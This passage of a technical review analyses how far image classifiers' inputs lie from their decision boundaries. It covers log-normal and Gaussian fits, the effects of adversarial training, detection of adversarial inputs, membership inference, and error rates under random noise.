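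Bosman and colleagues suggest that a fitted distribution could let researchers judge a network's robustness without measuring a large number of images. That could work for a perturbation budget near the middle of the distribution, where the fitted curve must be fairly close to the measured one. At very small budgets, the fitted curve could be wrong by a large factor and still pass the goodness-of-fit test.

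Bosman and colleagues also measured distances for up to 400 additional training images on five of the networks. A direct comparison found no significant difference between these distances and the original ones for any network, but the log-normal curve no longer passed the goodness-of-fit test. Bosman and colleagues attribute this to the test, which they describe as too conservative for large samples, especially when the data are discrete.

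A simpler explanation is that the larger samples revealed real departures from the log-normal. With 400 images, the standard threshold falls from 0.136 to 0.068, so the test detects gaps half as large. A larger sample does not make the test reject a correct curve more often.

Rounding the distances down to a grid of 0.002 steps creates a gap of about 0.03 in the two networks with the most tightly packed distances, even if the curve is fitted to the rounded values. In the other three, the gap is only about 0.015, much too small to cause a rejection by itself. These are rough calculations from the published means and standard deviations. They don't rule out that the distances are only close to log-normal, with differences too small to detect with 100 images.

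Sample size also limits the comparison between training and test images. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two distributions for any of the 12 networks. With about 100 images in each sample, the significance test detects a difference only if the measured curves are at least 0.19 apart, so a network could be noticeably less robust on test images without the difference being significant.

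### Adversarial training and other datasets

The log-normal result did not extend reliably beyond the original 12 networks. Bosman and colleagues retrained two of the fully connected MNIST networks on attacked images, making one version of each with the single-step fast gradient sign method and another with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several steps. They also measured fully connected networks for CIFAR-10 and for German traffic signs, and convolutional networks for all three datasets.

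For each network kept for analysis, the next table shows whether the log-normal curve passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the training images, the test images, both or neither. It also gives the percentage of test images for which time-outs or memory errors left a gap between the largest radius proven safe and the smallest proven unsafe.

| Network | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training | PGD adversarial training |
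|---|---|---|---|
| nn (MNIST) | Both, 5% | Neither, 31% | Neither, 35% |
| relu_4_1024 (MNIST) | Both, 19% | Neither, 36% | Training only, 31% |
| 6_256 (traffic signs) | Neither, 25% | Both, 66% | Both, 67% |
| 7_1024 (traffic signs) | Neither, 63% | Training only, 76% | Test only, 85% |

| Convolutional network | Ordinary training | Other training methods |
|---|---|---|
| convSmall (MNIST) | Neither, 76% | DiffAI: training only, 73%; PGD: both, 98% |
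| convMedG (MNIST) | Neither, 78% | PGD at 0.1: neither, 99%; PGD at 0.3: neither, 100% |

DiffAI is a training method that uses approximate ranges of the network's possible outputs instead of individual attacked images. The figures 0.1 and 0.3 are the perturbation sizes used in training.

The best evidence comes from the two fully connected MNIST networks. Both passed on both sets of images after ordinary training, but none of the four versions retrained adversarially did. Time-outs were more common for the retrained versions, but the average gap between the proven safe and unsafe radii was still only 0.003, compared with average distances of 0.17 to 0.29. Errors that small are unlikely to account for the change in shape.

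For traffic signs the pattern was almost the reverse. Both fully connected networks failed with ordinary training, and the smaller one passed after either kind of adversarial training. But these measurements are much less precise. For the larger network trained with PGD, the average gap between safe and unsafe radii was 0.029, about twice the average distance of 0.015 recorded on test images. With that much uncertainty, the recorded values may reflect where the verifier ran out of time more than where the decision boundary lies.

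Another problem with the traffic-sign results is that the lowest recorded distance for most of these networks was zero, which is impossible under a log-normal distribution. Bosman and colleagues marked the test as invalid for the convolutional networks for this reason. They still reported passes and failures for the fully connected ones, without explaining how they handled the zeros.

The log-normal shape did not fit the distances for convolutional MNIST networks, even those with ordinary training. The shape may be particular to fully connected networks, or the poor fit may be a result of searches that timed out. About three-quarters of the searches for the two ordinarily trained networks ended with an unresolved gap, which averaged 0.012 for one network and 0.016 for the other. These gaps are around a tenth of the average distance, large enough to alter the measured shape.

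CIFAR-10 was harder still. The verifier could not answer a single query for 19% to 62% of the images, depending on the network, and Bosman and colleagues excluded all the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis. Several of these distributions had passed the test, but passing is very weak evidence with so few images. One residual network (a convolutional design with shortcuts between layers) passed on only 17 test images, a sample so small that the test rejects a curve only if the gap exceeds about 0.32.

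Of the 12 adversarially trained networks that remained in the analysis, only three passed on both training and test images. In those three, time-outs or memory errors affected at least 66% of the test images. This supports the paper's conclusion that distances for adversarially trained networks generally don't follow a log-normal distribution, although the evidence is strong only for the fully connected MNIST networks. The largest network that passed with reasonably complete measurements, relu_4_1024, has about 3,000 neurons. Neither paper tested a distribution for a network on the scale of those used for ImageNet photographs.

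### A possible reason for the log-normal shape

In 2021, Chmiel and colleagues found that the gradients of conventionally trained networks are close to log-normal. Bosman and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation for the shape of the distances, that the gradients might loosely influence them, but leave the exact mechanism open.

The linear formula shows how this could work. If the boundary is roughly flat near an input, the distance is about the logit gap divided by the length of the gradient of that gap. Taking logarithms gives

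log r = log(logit gap) − log(gradient length).

If the logarithms of the logit gap and the gradient length are normal and independent, their difference is also normal, so r is log-normal. The same holds if the logit gap is nearly constant and only the gradient length varies.

However, it is uncertain whether the 2021 finding applies to this formula. Chmiel and colleagues studied the individual gradient values passed back through a network's layers during training. The formula uses the length of the gradient with respect to the input, and the explanation depends on how that length varies from image to image. A log-normal distribution of the individual values doesn't guarantee a log-normal distribution of the lengths. The explanation also works only if the logit gaps have a suitable distribution, and Bosman and colleagues did not examine whether they do.

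The convolutional MNIST networks are a possible counterexample, because they had ordinary training and still failed the log-normal test. But too many searches were incomplete for this result to rule the explanation out. A direct test would measure the logit gap and gradient length for each image in the 12 original networks, and check whether their ratio reproduces the verified distances.

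## Why do distances differ between inputs and between networks?

The distance r(x) depends on both the image and the network. An image close to one network's boundary tends to be close to another's, with many exceptions. The training method can matter more than either the image or the network's design. Retraining one MNIST network on attacked images, for example, made its average distance nine times larger.

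### The same images on different networks

For each pair of their 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, Bosman and colleagues took the images that both networks classified correctly and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two networks' distances. The correlation is 1 if both networks put the images in the same order of distance, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| | Training images | Test images |
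|---|---|---|
| Average of the 66 pairs | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Lowest pair | 0.18 (net and relu_4_1024) | 0.13 (the same pair) |
| Highest pair | 0.82 (relu_6_100 and relu_6_200) | 0.72 (net_256x4 and net_256x6) |

The ranking of images by distance on one network predicts only about 30% of the variation in the ranking on another for training images, and 15% for test images, as measured by the squared correlation. The images that most easily fool one network are therefore a poor guide to those that most easily fool another. Rankings are more similar between networks with similar designs. The pair with the highest correlation on training images differs only in having 100 or 200 units per layer. The wrong digit that a perturbed image is classified as can also differ between networks.

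The correlation is lower on test images than on training images for 61 of the 66 pairs of networks. Bosman and colleagues suggest that training makes networks similarly robust on the images they all learned from. This is plausible, but all 66 comparisons use the same 100 or so test images. A single correlation from that many images has a standard error of about 0.1, so another sample of images could give a smaller difference.

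### Differences between digits

Some of the variation between images comes from which digit they show. *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (Bosman, Münz and colleagues, 2024) measured distances for three of the same networks on 100 training and 100 test images of each digit, and compared the distributions for every pair of digits. If the digit made no difference, about two of the 45 pairs would have p-values below 0.05 by chance on each network. On test images, the published p-values are below 0.05 for 33 pairs on "net", 36 on "relu_4_1024" and 38 on "net_256x4".

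For the network "net", most pairs of digits have different distance distributions, even though its test accuracy is similar for every digit (between 96.8% and 99.0%). These differences vary by network, so one network can be more robust than another on some digits and less robust on others.

Distances may differ between inputs because r(x) is the distance to the nearest other class, so one close class is enough to make it small. Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured the smallest change that would turn each image of a nine into a particular other digit. The distributions of these distances differed significantly for most pairs of target digits. On the network "net", the distances from nine to six fell into three clusters, which the study does not explain.

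### How the boundary moves during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked distances while training networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they used DeepFool to estimate the distances of 1,000 training and 1,000 test images.

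The average distance jumped after the first epoch and then fell. It fell fastest in the early epochs, but kept falling when the error rate was already low and barely changing. In the 40 epochs plotted for Fashion-MNIST, it never returned to its early peak. DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the minimum distance, so part of the fall could come from the attack working better on the later networks.

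Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss function contributes to the fall. It penalises wrong outputs, so training pushes the decision boundary towards misclassified images. Once the boundary passes an image, the image is classified correctly but is still very close to the boundary, which lowers the average distance for correctly classified images. They say this can't be the whole explanation, because correctly classified images in general also moved closer to the boundary.

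The distance can fall under the linear formula while the logit gap grows, as long as the gradient's length grows faster. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* that the gaps grow quickly in ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Combining the two results is speculative, since they come from different networks and neither paper tracked the gradient lengths.

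A falling average also doesn't show that the closest images are becoming easier to fool, as Wu and Yu's linear classifier illustrated.

### The shift from adversarial training

Adversarial training largely prevents the fall in average distance. When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half the images in each training batch with PGD adversarial examples, the average distance on Fashion-MNIST declined only slightly after its early jump. On MNIST it rose, and the average l2 distance was nearly twice as large as with ordinary training, even though the training attacks were l∞ attacks.

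The verified l∞ distances from Bosman and colleagues shift more. The table gives the average recorded distance on training images for fully connected networks, with the training attack size in brackets.

| Network | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| nn (MNIST) | 0.030 | 0.188 (0.2) | 0.270 (0.3) |
| relu_4_1024 (MNIST) | 0.073 | 0.244 (0.2) | 0.290 (0.3) |
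| 6_256 (traffic signs) | 0.009 | 0.023 (0.031) | 0.027 (0.031) |
| 7_1024 (traffic signs) | 0.007 | 0.015 (0.031) | 0.015 (0.031) |

On MNIST, the average distance after adversarial training is close to the size of the training attack. For the convolutional network convMedG, the average was 0.127 with ordinary training, 0.135 after training against attacks of size 0.1, and 0.279 after training against attacks of size 0.3. A likely reason is that the training attack never includes larger changes, so nothing pushes the boundary much further out. For the other convolutional MNIST network, convSmall, PGD training raised the average only from 0.144 to 0.156. Time-outs left an average gap of 0.037 between the proven safe and unsafe radii on its test images, so the true increase could be larger.

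These averages leave out misclassified images, and PGD training reduced the test accuracy of relu_4_1024 from 94% to 78%. Excluding difficult images raises the average, but only slightly here. The retrained network classified 85 of the 100 training images correctly, compared with 93 before. Dropping eight of the original network's 93 images could raise its average from 0.073 to at most 0.08, far below the retrained network's 0.290.

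Training that increases the average distance doesn't always increase the smallest distance as much. Single-step training made the average distance for "nn" six times larger, but the smallest recorded distance on training images stayed at 0.001. For relu_4_1024, the smallest distance after single-step training was 0.077 on training images but only 0.017 on test images.

Adversarial training shrinks the logit gap but increases the distance. Seguin and colleagues found this in a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 41.5%. The linear formula implies that the gradient shrank by a larger factor than the gap.

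Training also changes which images a network is confident about. Seguin and colleagues ranked the images in each class by confidence and counted the images whose rank differed between two networks by more than half the length of the list. This was 11.8% of images for an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, and about 1.1% for two adversarially trained networks. Two unrelated rankings would give about 25%. Although confidence is different from distance, the result suggests that adversarial training does more than multiply every image's distance from the boundary by the same factor.

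### Misclassified and adversarial inputs

Inputs that a network gets wrong usually lie closer to the boundary than those it gets right. For the first network in their comparison, a small MNIST network with 95.8% accuracy, Liu and colleagues give these averages:

| Type of input | Average proven l∞ distance |
|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 0.0227 |
| Misclassified, not attacked | 0.0056 |
| Fast gradient sign attack, step 0.1 | 0.0091 |
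| Fast gradient sign attack, step 0.05 | 0.0066 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.0020 |
| HopSkipJump attack | 0.0009 |

Each average covers only ten inputs, and the distances are lower bounds from an incomplete verifier. But correctly classified inputs had a larger average distance than misclassified ones on all 34 networks, and Mickisch and colleagues found the same difference with DeepFool.

Adversarial inputs have small distances because of how the attacks make them. Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump (which uses only the network's output labels) both minimise the change to the input, so their results lie just past the boundary. The fast gradient sign attack takes a step of fixed size, so it can land well past the boundary, especially with the larger step.

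The detector that Liu and colleagues built on this difference needs only one verifier query per input, to check whether the proven distance reaches a threshold. These are its rejection rates for a convolutional MNIST network, with 100 inputs of each type:

| Threshold | Correct | Misclassified | Fast gradient sign, step 0.1 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% | 62% | 89% |
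| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

With no attacker present, most of the rejected images would be ones the network had classified correctly. The network has an accuracy of 98.6%, so 10,000 ordinary images would include about 140 errors. By the rates above, a threshold of 0.010 would reject about 100 of those errors and about 300 correct images. Accuracy on the remaining images would rise to about 99.6%. (These totals are calculated here.)

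An attacker who knows the threshold can aim for a point further past the boundary. With a two-class linear classifier, a change of just over 0.02 is enough to misclassify an image at distance 0.02, and a change of 0.03 puts it 0.01 past the boundary. A change of 0.03 is about eight of the 255 brightness steps, which is still small. In the table, 5% of the fast gradient sign examples passed the 0.010 threshold without any attempt to evade it. On a CIFAR-10 network with ReLU units, fast gradient sign examples with a step of 0.1 had the same average distance as correct inputs, 0.0017.

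Liu and colleagues expected such examples to be hard to find on an accurate network. They combined the threshold with a check for whether the distances were normally distributed. On a random mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs, the combined rule accepted some adversarial inputs that the threshold alone would have rejected. They did not test an attack designed to defeat either rule.

Misclassified inputs are close to the boundary only while the network fits the data well. *Concept Drift Detection Using the Distance to the Decision Boundary* (Laanen, 2024) studied artificial data streams in which the correct labels changed over time. After such a change, the network misclassifies whole regions of inputs, including inputs far from the boundary. Laanen therefore used an increase in the misclassified inputs' distance to the boundary to detect the change. This method gave fewer false alarms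 on average than monitoring the error rate, but it did not consistently detect the change sooner.

### Training images and test images

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test distances in their 12 MNIST networks. This seems to conflict with research on membership inference, the task of determining whether a particular input was in a network's training set. One common method is to guess that it was if the input lies far from the decision boundary.

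*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) reports that, on one CIFAR-10 network, the average l2 distance found by HopSkipJump was 1.08 for training images and 0.11 for other images. The paper also estimated lower bounds on the distance for 24 networks on four datasets, and the average bound was larger for training images on 23 of the networks. The differences generally grew with overfitting, meaning how much better a network does on its training data than on new data.

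*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) gives success rates for using an input's distance to guess whether it was in the training set, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Misclassified inputs count as distance zero. The paper compares this method with a simpler rule that guesses "training" whenever the network's output is correct.

| Network | Correctness only | Distance |
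|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 training images | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 30,000 training images | 83.5% | 88.0% |

These success rates give the gap that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures. If half the inputs come from the training set, the success rate is 1/2 + D/2, where D is the vertical gap between the two cumulative distance curves at the chosen threshold. A rate of 57.8% therefore gives D = 0.156. Correctness alone accounts for 0.064 of this gap, leaving about 0.09 for differences among correctly classified images, the only ones that Bosman and colleagues measured.

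That is well below the 0.19 their test needs with about 100 images per group, so the test would often miss it. Sample size can therefore explain why they found no difference even if a small one exists.

The differences on the CIFAR networks are much larger and would be obvious with 100 images, so sample size can't explain them. Those networks were heavily overfitted. The 83.5% for CIFAR-100 implies that accuracy was 67 percentage points higher on training images than on new ones. For the 12 MNIST networks, the gap in accuracy was at most 1.9 points, so we should expect a much smaller difference in distance.

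The MNIST networks also show signs of a small difference between training and test images. The average distance was larger for training images on ten of the 12 networks and equal on the other two. Overall, it was about 7% smaller for test images. However, all 12 networks used nearly the same images, so a slightly harder set of test images could produce the same pattern.

In the 2024 study by Bosman, Münz and colleagues, training and test distances differed significantly on the network "net", but not on the other two networks. Each group had about 1,000 images, enough to detect a gap of about 0.06. In separate comparisons for each digit, the published p-values were below 0.05 in eight of 30 cases, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Mickisch and colleagues saw no difference with 1,000 images in each group, but they compared averages of DeepFool estimates, not whole distributions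 of verified distances.

Even where the averages differ, the distance is a weak guide to whether a particular image was in the training set. *OSLO* (2024) notes that attacks based on distance struggle to identify many training images while keeping false alarms rare. This is partly because the distance estimates are poor. In *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023), the usual form of HopSkipJump failed to find the best distance for more than half of the images. Inputs from outside the training set can also lie further from the boundary than those in it. *XposedMIA* (2026) describes such cases and uses a calibration set to decide whether a large distance should count for or against membership.

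## When is a Gaussian or one-sided model justified?

A Gaussian describes the signed distance exactly in one simple case, where two classes each follow a Gaussian and a linear classifier separates them. Real classifiers differ from this case in several ways. Most published measurements also cover only correctly classified inputs, whose distances can't be Gaussian even in the simple case.

### Two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier

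Suppose the inputs of two equally common classes have means m and −m. Each coordinate of an input x varies independently around its mean with standard deviation τ. The classifier outputs the first class when w·x is positive and the second when it is negative.

By the linear formula, the signed distance of an input from the first class is w·x / ‖w‖. This is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian, with mean μ = w·m / ‖w‖. Its standard deviation is still τ, because dividing by ‖w‖ makes the squared weights add up to 1. For the second class, the mean and the correct sign of the score both flip, so the signed distance has the same distribution.

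With a budget of ε, the classifier is wrong on every input whose signed distance is at most ε. The total error is therefore

total error = Φ((ε − μ)/τ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Setting ε to zero gives the clean error, Φ(−μ/τ).

For μ = 2 and τ = 1, the clean error is Φ(−2) = 2.28%. At ε = 0.1 the total error is Φ(−1.9) = 2.87%, so the attacker adds about 0.6 percentage points. At ε = 1 the total error is 15.9%, and at ε = 2 it is 50%, because half the inputs lie closer to the boundary than the mean.

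*Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (Shi and Ding, 2019) derives a more general version of this formula and checks it by simulation. Shi and Ding generated 5,000 points with 361 numbers each, trained a linear support vector machine (a classifier that seeks the widest gap between two classes) on 4,000 of them, and measured its errors on the other 1,000. Over 1,000 repetitions of each setting, the average error rates agreed closely with the formula. The largest attack budget they used was 5.7, or 30% of the typical length of the random variation in an input. By the formula, a classifier with μ = 5.7 and τ = 1 makes about six errors per billion clean inputs, but an attacker with that budget can fool it on half of those inputs.

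An attack with budget ε raises the error rate as much as moving both classes ε closer to the boundary would. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues proved in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) that for two such classes no classifier, however complex, has a lower total error under l2 attack than the best linear one. If the classes are equally common, the same boundary is best for every budget below half the distance between the class means.

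Unequal class frequencies are enough to make a single Gaussian the wrong model. In an example from Dobriban and colleagues, the class means are at 1 and −1, the standard deviation is 1, and only 20% of inputs belong to the class at 1. The boundary with the lowest clean error is at 0.69. The signed distances average 0.31 for the rare class and 1.69 for the common one, so their overall distribution is a mixture of two Gaussians. For a perturbation budget of 0.5, the best boundary moves to 1.39, which is past the mean of the rare class, so it misclassifies most inputs from that class.

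The Gaussian result also holds in other norms. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves that a linear classifier is also optimal under l∞ attack. Changing the norm only rescales a linear classifier's distances, so the clean error stays the same, and μ and τ change by the same factor, which depends on how the weights are spread out.

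*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives an example of two problems with the same clean error but very different robust errors. The difference between the classes is spread evenly over all 784 pixels in the first problem and is all in one pixel in the second. The best classifier has μ/τ = 6 in both, for a clean error of about one in a billion. The mean l∞ distance is 0.214 in the first problem and 6 in the second. A perturbation budget of 0.214 therefore raises the error to 50% in the first, but leaves it below one in 100 million in the second.

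### Why projections are often close to Gaussian

A linear classifier uses an image x only through w·x, its projection onto a single direction. Projections of complicated data are often close to Gaussian, even when the data, like images, are not. The basic reason is the central limit theorem: a sum of many independent quantities is nearly Gaussian if no small group of them dominates it. For example, if each of 784 pixels is independently −1 or 1 at random, the projection is very close to Gaussian when the classifier weights all the pixels equally, but has only two possible values when the classifier uses only one pixel.

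Projections of images can be close to Gaussian even though neighbouring pixels are far from independent. According to *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008), most one-dimensional projections are close to Gaussian if the data vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to each other.

If the lengths vary, most projections look like a mixture of Gaussians with the same centre and different widths. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) gives exact conditions for this. Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012), in *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, found this pattern in random projections of MNIST images of the digit one. They also point out that two well-separated clusters usually remain two clusters after projection, so the result is more useful for each cluster separately. For a classifier, that means looking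 at the signed distances one class at a time.

A mixture of Gaussians with different widths can look Gaussian in the middle and still have many more inputs near the boundary than a single Gaussian would. Suppose the signed distances are Gaussian with mean 4, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for half the inputs and 1.5 for the other half. Then 0.19% of inputs fall below zero. A single Gaussian with the same mean and overall standard deviation has only 0.017% there, about a tenth as many.

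The theorems aren't precise enough to rule out such differences. Dasgupta and colleagues' general bound on the gap between the projection and the mixture shrinks as the inverse fourth root of the dimension. For 784 pixels, even without its constants, the bound is about 0.19, far larger than the clean error of 0.023 in the example with μ = 2. These results can explain a bell-shaped histogram, but they can't justify using a Gaussian for its lower tail.

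These results also apply only to *most* directions, and training does not choose a direction at random. When Dasgupta and colleagues projected the same images of the digit 1 onto the directions in which they vary most, the projections no longer looked Gaussian. *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found* (Montanari and Zhou, 2024) shows that even a sample of exactly Gaussian data looks non-Gaussian in some exceptional directions if the number of points is comparable to the number of dimensions.

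Training can find directions along which the data aren't Gaussian. Shi and Ding mention that support vector machines tend to place more training data near the boundary than the Gaussian model implies. Their formula still worked because they tested it on new points that weren't used to choose the direction.

### Several classes and curved boundaries

With more than two classes, even if the distance to each rival class is Gaussian, the smallest of them is not. *Gate–Level Statistical Timing Analysis* (2024) gives the density of the larger of two independent Gaussian quantities, and flipping the signs gives the density of the smaller:

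f₁(z)(1 − F₂(z)) + f₂(z)(1 − F₁(z)),

where f₁ and f₂ are the two densities and F₁ and F₂ the cumulative curves. Each term covers the case where one rival is at distance z and the other is further away.

With two independent rival classes, each with μ = 2 and τ = 1, the clean error is 1 − 0.9772² = 4.5%, nearly twice the two-class figure. At ε = 0.1, the total error is 5.7%. Distances to different rivals are usually correlated because they all depend on the correct class's score. *Lancaster correlation* (2023) proves that the larger of two correlated Gaussians with mean zero and equal spread follows a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with one longer tail. For the smaller of the two, the longer tail is on the left, towards the boundary.

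A Gaussian model can greatly underestimate the lower tail. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, so each input has nine rivals, and the signed distances to them are independent Gaussians with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The smallest of the nine distances is negative for 0.029% of inputs. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation as that minimum puts only 0.0013% below zero, about a twentieth as much.

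A class between two others has a more unusual distribution of distances. Dobriban and colleagues study three Gaussian classes whose means lie on a line. If the means are −4, 0 and 4, with standard deviation 1 and equal class frequencies, the boundaries are at −2 and 2. An input from the middle class can cross either boundary, so its signed distance to the nearest one is 2 minus its distance from the centre. The density of these signed distances is highest at 2 and zero above it. The clean error of the middle class is 4.6%, twice that of each outer class.

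A curved boundary changes both the shape of the distance distribution and the error rate. Suppose the inputs of one class follow a two-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each direction, and the boundary is a circle of radius 3 around their mean. An input's distance from the centre then follows a Rayleigh distribution, which is skewed, and 1.1% of the inputs fall outside the circle. If the boundary were a straight line at the same distance from the mean, 0.13% would fall beyond it.

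In 784 dimensions, the distance from the centre is close to Gaussian again, but its standard deviation is about 0.71 instead of 1. A bell-shaped histogram therefore doesn't prove that the boundary is flat. The optimal boundary between two Gaussian classes is curved if their spreads differ. Dobriban and colleagues describe earlier work in which one class becomes extremely thin in some direction, and almost all of its points lie close to that boundary.

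### Leaving out the misclassified inputs

In the two-class case, the part of the Gaussian below zero consists of the misclassified inputs. Most of the measurements in earlier sections exclude these inputs, which leaves the part above zero, rescaled to have area 1. This is a truncated normal distribution.

For μ = 2 and τ = 1, the remaining distances have a mean of 2.06 and a standard deviation of 0.94. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation puts 1.5% of its area below zero, where there are no remaining inputs, and 1.9% below 0.1, about three times the true share of 0.61%. Ignoring the negative part leaves only about 0.45% between 0 and 0.1, which is too little. So a Gaussian fitted to unsigned distances is wrong near zero even when the signed distances are exactly Gaussian.

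Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, trained three linear ten-class classifiers on MNIST with different amounts of regularization (a penalty on large weights). For each classifier, they used a line search along the gradient to find the distances at which correct outputs became wrong, and approximated these distances with a Gaussian.

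| Regularization | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Ratio | Gaussian area below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.274 | 0.151 | 0.55 | 3.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.472 | 0.253 | 0.54 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 1.272 | 0.665 | 0.52 | 2.8% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their Gaussian implies about 3% extra errors with no perturbation, because it allows negative distances and real distances are only positive. They had already counted the misclassified images separately, so this 3% doesn't correspond to any images in the data.

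A truncated normal has no such surplus, and it can be checked, because the area cut off should equal the clean error. Truncated normals with the ratios in the table would have cut-off areas of about 7.9%, 6.7% and 5.7%. The measured clean errors were 6.0%, 6.3% and 8.9%. The sizes are similar, but the order is reversed, so the two-class model does not explain how these classifiers differ. There is no reason to expect it to, because the classifiers have ten classes.

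For an accurate classifier, the truncation is hard to detect. If the clean error is 1%, the truncation removes only about 1% of the Gaussian. This is one reason an ordinary normal curve can pass the tests on real networks described earlier, even though it allows negative distances.

### Four one-sided curves

The simplest alternatives to a Gaussian give negative distances zero probability. In the table, φ is the standard normal density, s is a scale, and a and v are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the distance.

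| Distribution | Density for r > 0 | Value at zero | Slope at zero | Standard deviation / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | φ((r − μ)/τ) / (τ Φ(μ/τ)) | φ(μ/τ) / (τ Φ(μ/τ)) | μ/τ² times the value at zero | Varies; at most 0.756 if μ ≥ 0 |
| Half-normal | √(2/π) exp(−r²/2s²) / s | 0.798/s | 0 | 0.756 |
| Rayleigh | r exp(−r²/2s²) / s² | 0 | 1/s² | 0.523 |
| Log-normal | exp(−(ln r − a)²/2v²) / (r v √(2π)) | 0 | 0 | √(exp(v²) − 1) |

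The truncated normal assumes that some correctly classified inputs lie right next to the boundary, and that the density continues smoothly across it to the misclassified inputs on the other side. If μ is positive, the density rises with distance from the boundary up to μ.

The half-normal is a truncated normal with μ = 0. Its density is highest at the boundary, so the smallest distances are the most common. If it described the two-class case, the classifier would get half of all inputs wrong. An accurate classifier could still have half-normal distances, but they would need a different explanation.

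Under a Rayleigh distribution, the density of inputs close to the boundary is roughly proportional to their distance from it, falling to zero on the boundary itself. This distribution arises as the distance from a point in a plane when both coordinates are Gaussian, but a decision boundary is usually a surface rather than a point. *Improved Classification Rates under Refined Margin Conditions* (Blaschzyk and Steinwart, 2016) proves that the volume within a small distance δ of a sufficiently regular boundary grows at most in proportion to δ. For a flat boundary it grows exactly in proportion, so the Rayleigh shape requires the data to become sparser near the boundary.

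The log-normal makes the strongest assumption. Its density is so flat at zero that the region next to the boundary is almost empty.

The margin exponent from learning theory measures this difference. *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions* (García and Petersen, 2025) defines it as a number γ for which the share of inputs within ε of the boundary is at most Cε^γ, for some constant C. A larger γ means fewer inputs close to the boundary. The largest possible γ is 1 for the truncated normal and half-normal, and 2 for the Rayleigh. The log-normal satisfies the condition for every γ. This definition uses the true boundary between the classes, but the same calculation applies to the boundary of a trained network.

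The next table shows what these assumptions mean for small budgets. All four distributions have a mean of 1, and all except the half-normal have the Rayleigh's standard deviation of 0.523.

| Distribution | Share within 0.1 | Share within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Truncated normal | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Rayleigh | 0.78% | 0.20% |
| Log-normal | 0.0005% | 0.0000003% |

Halving the budget roughly halves the share for the first two distributions and quarters it for the Rayleigh. For the log-normal, it divides the share by well over a thousand.

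The ratio of standard deviation to mean can rule out some of these curves but can't identify the right one. The ratios for Lyu and colleagues' classifiers, 0.52 to 0.55, are far below the half-normal's 0.756 and close to the Rayleigh's 0.523. But a truncated normal or a log-normal can have the same ratio, and the table shows how differently these curves behave near zero.

### Why the Gaussian is still convenient

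The sum of two independent Gaussian quantities is also Gaussian, and their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. Suppose random noise with standard deviation σ is present in every pixel. For a linear classifier, the noise shifts the signed distance by a Gaussian amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the signed distances were Gaussian to begin with, the error rate under noise is

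Φ(−μ / √(τ² + σ²)).

For μ = 2, τ = 1 and σ = 0.5, noise raises the error from 2.28% to 3.68%. None of the four one-sided curves keeps its shape when combined with Gaussian noise, and for the log-normal the error rate must be computed numerically.

Lyu and colleagues used the sum rule to estimate error rates under noise, and modeled the unsigned distances as Gaussian. They argued that the negative distances this model allows, which are impossible, matter little when the noise is large, but that the approximation may need adjusting when the noise is small. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, they replaced the Gaussian with a density that rises linearly from zero, because their histogram had that shape near the boundary.

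## How does a distance become a chance of error under random noise?

Random noise of the same length as the smallest adversarial perturbation rarely moves an input across the decision boundary, because little of it points toward the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the chance of crossing depends only on the distance and the noise level. The error rate is the average chance of error over all inputs, including the misclassified ones, which noise sometimes corrects.

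### One input and a flat boundary

Suppose noise adds an independent Gaussian amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an input at l2 distance r from a flat boundary. Movement parallel to the boundary brings the input no closer to it, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single Gaussian quantity with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates there are. The input crosses when it exceeds r, which has probability

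Q(r/σ) = 1 − Φ(r/σ),

the upper tail of the standard normal distribution. The probability is 16% when r = σ, 2.3% when r = 2σ, 0.13% when r = 3σ and about 3 in 100,000 when r = 4σ.

Structural engineers use the same formula, which they call the first-order reliability method. They find the nearest combination of conditions that makes a structure fail, measure its distance β in standard deviations, and estimate the probability of failure as Q(β). *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) applies it to soil slopes whose strength varies from place to place. Its three estimates of β, between 1.13 and 1.24, gave failure probabilities of 11% to 13%, all consistent with direct simulation.

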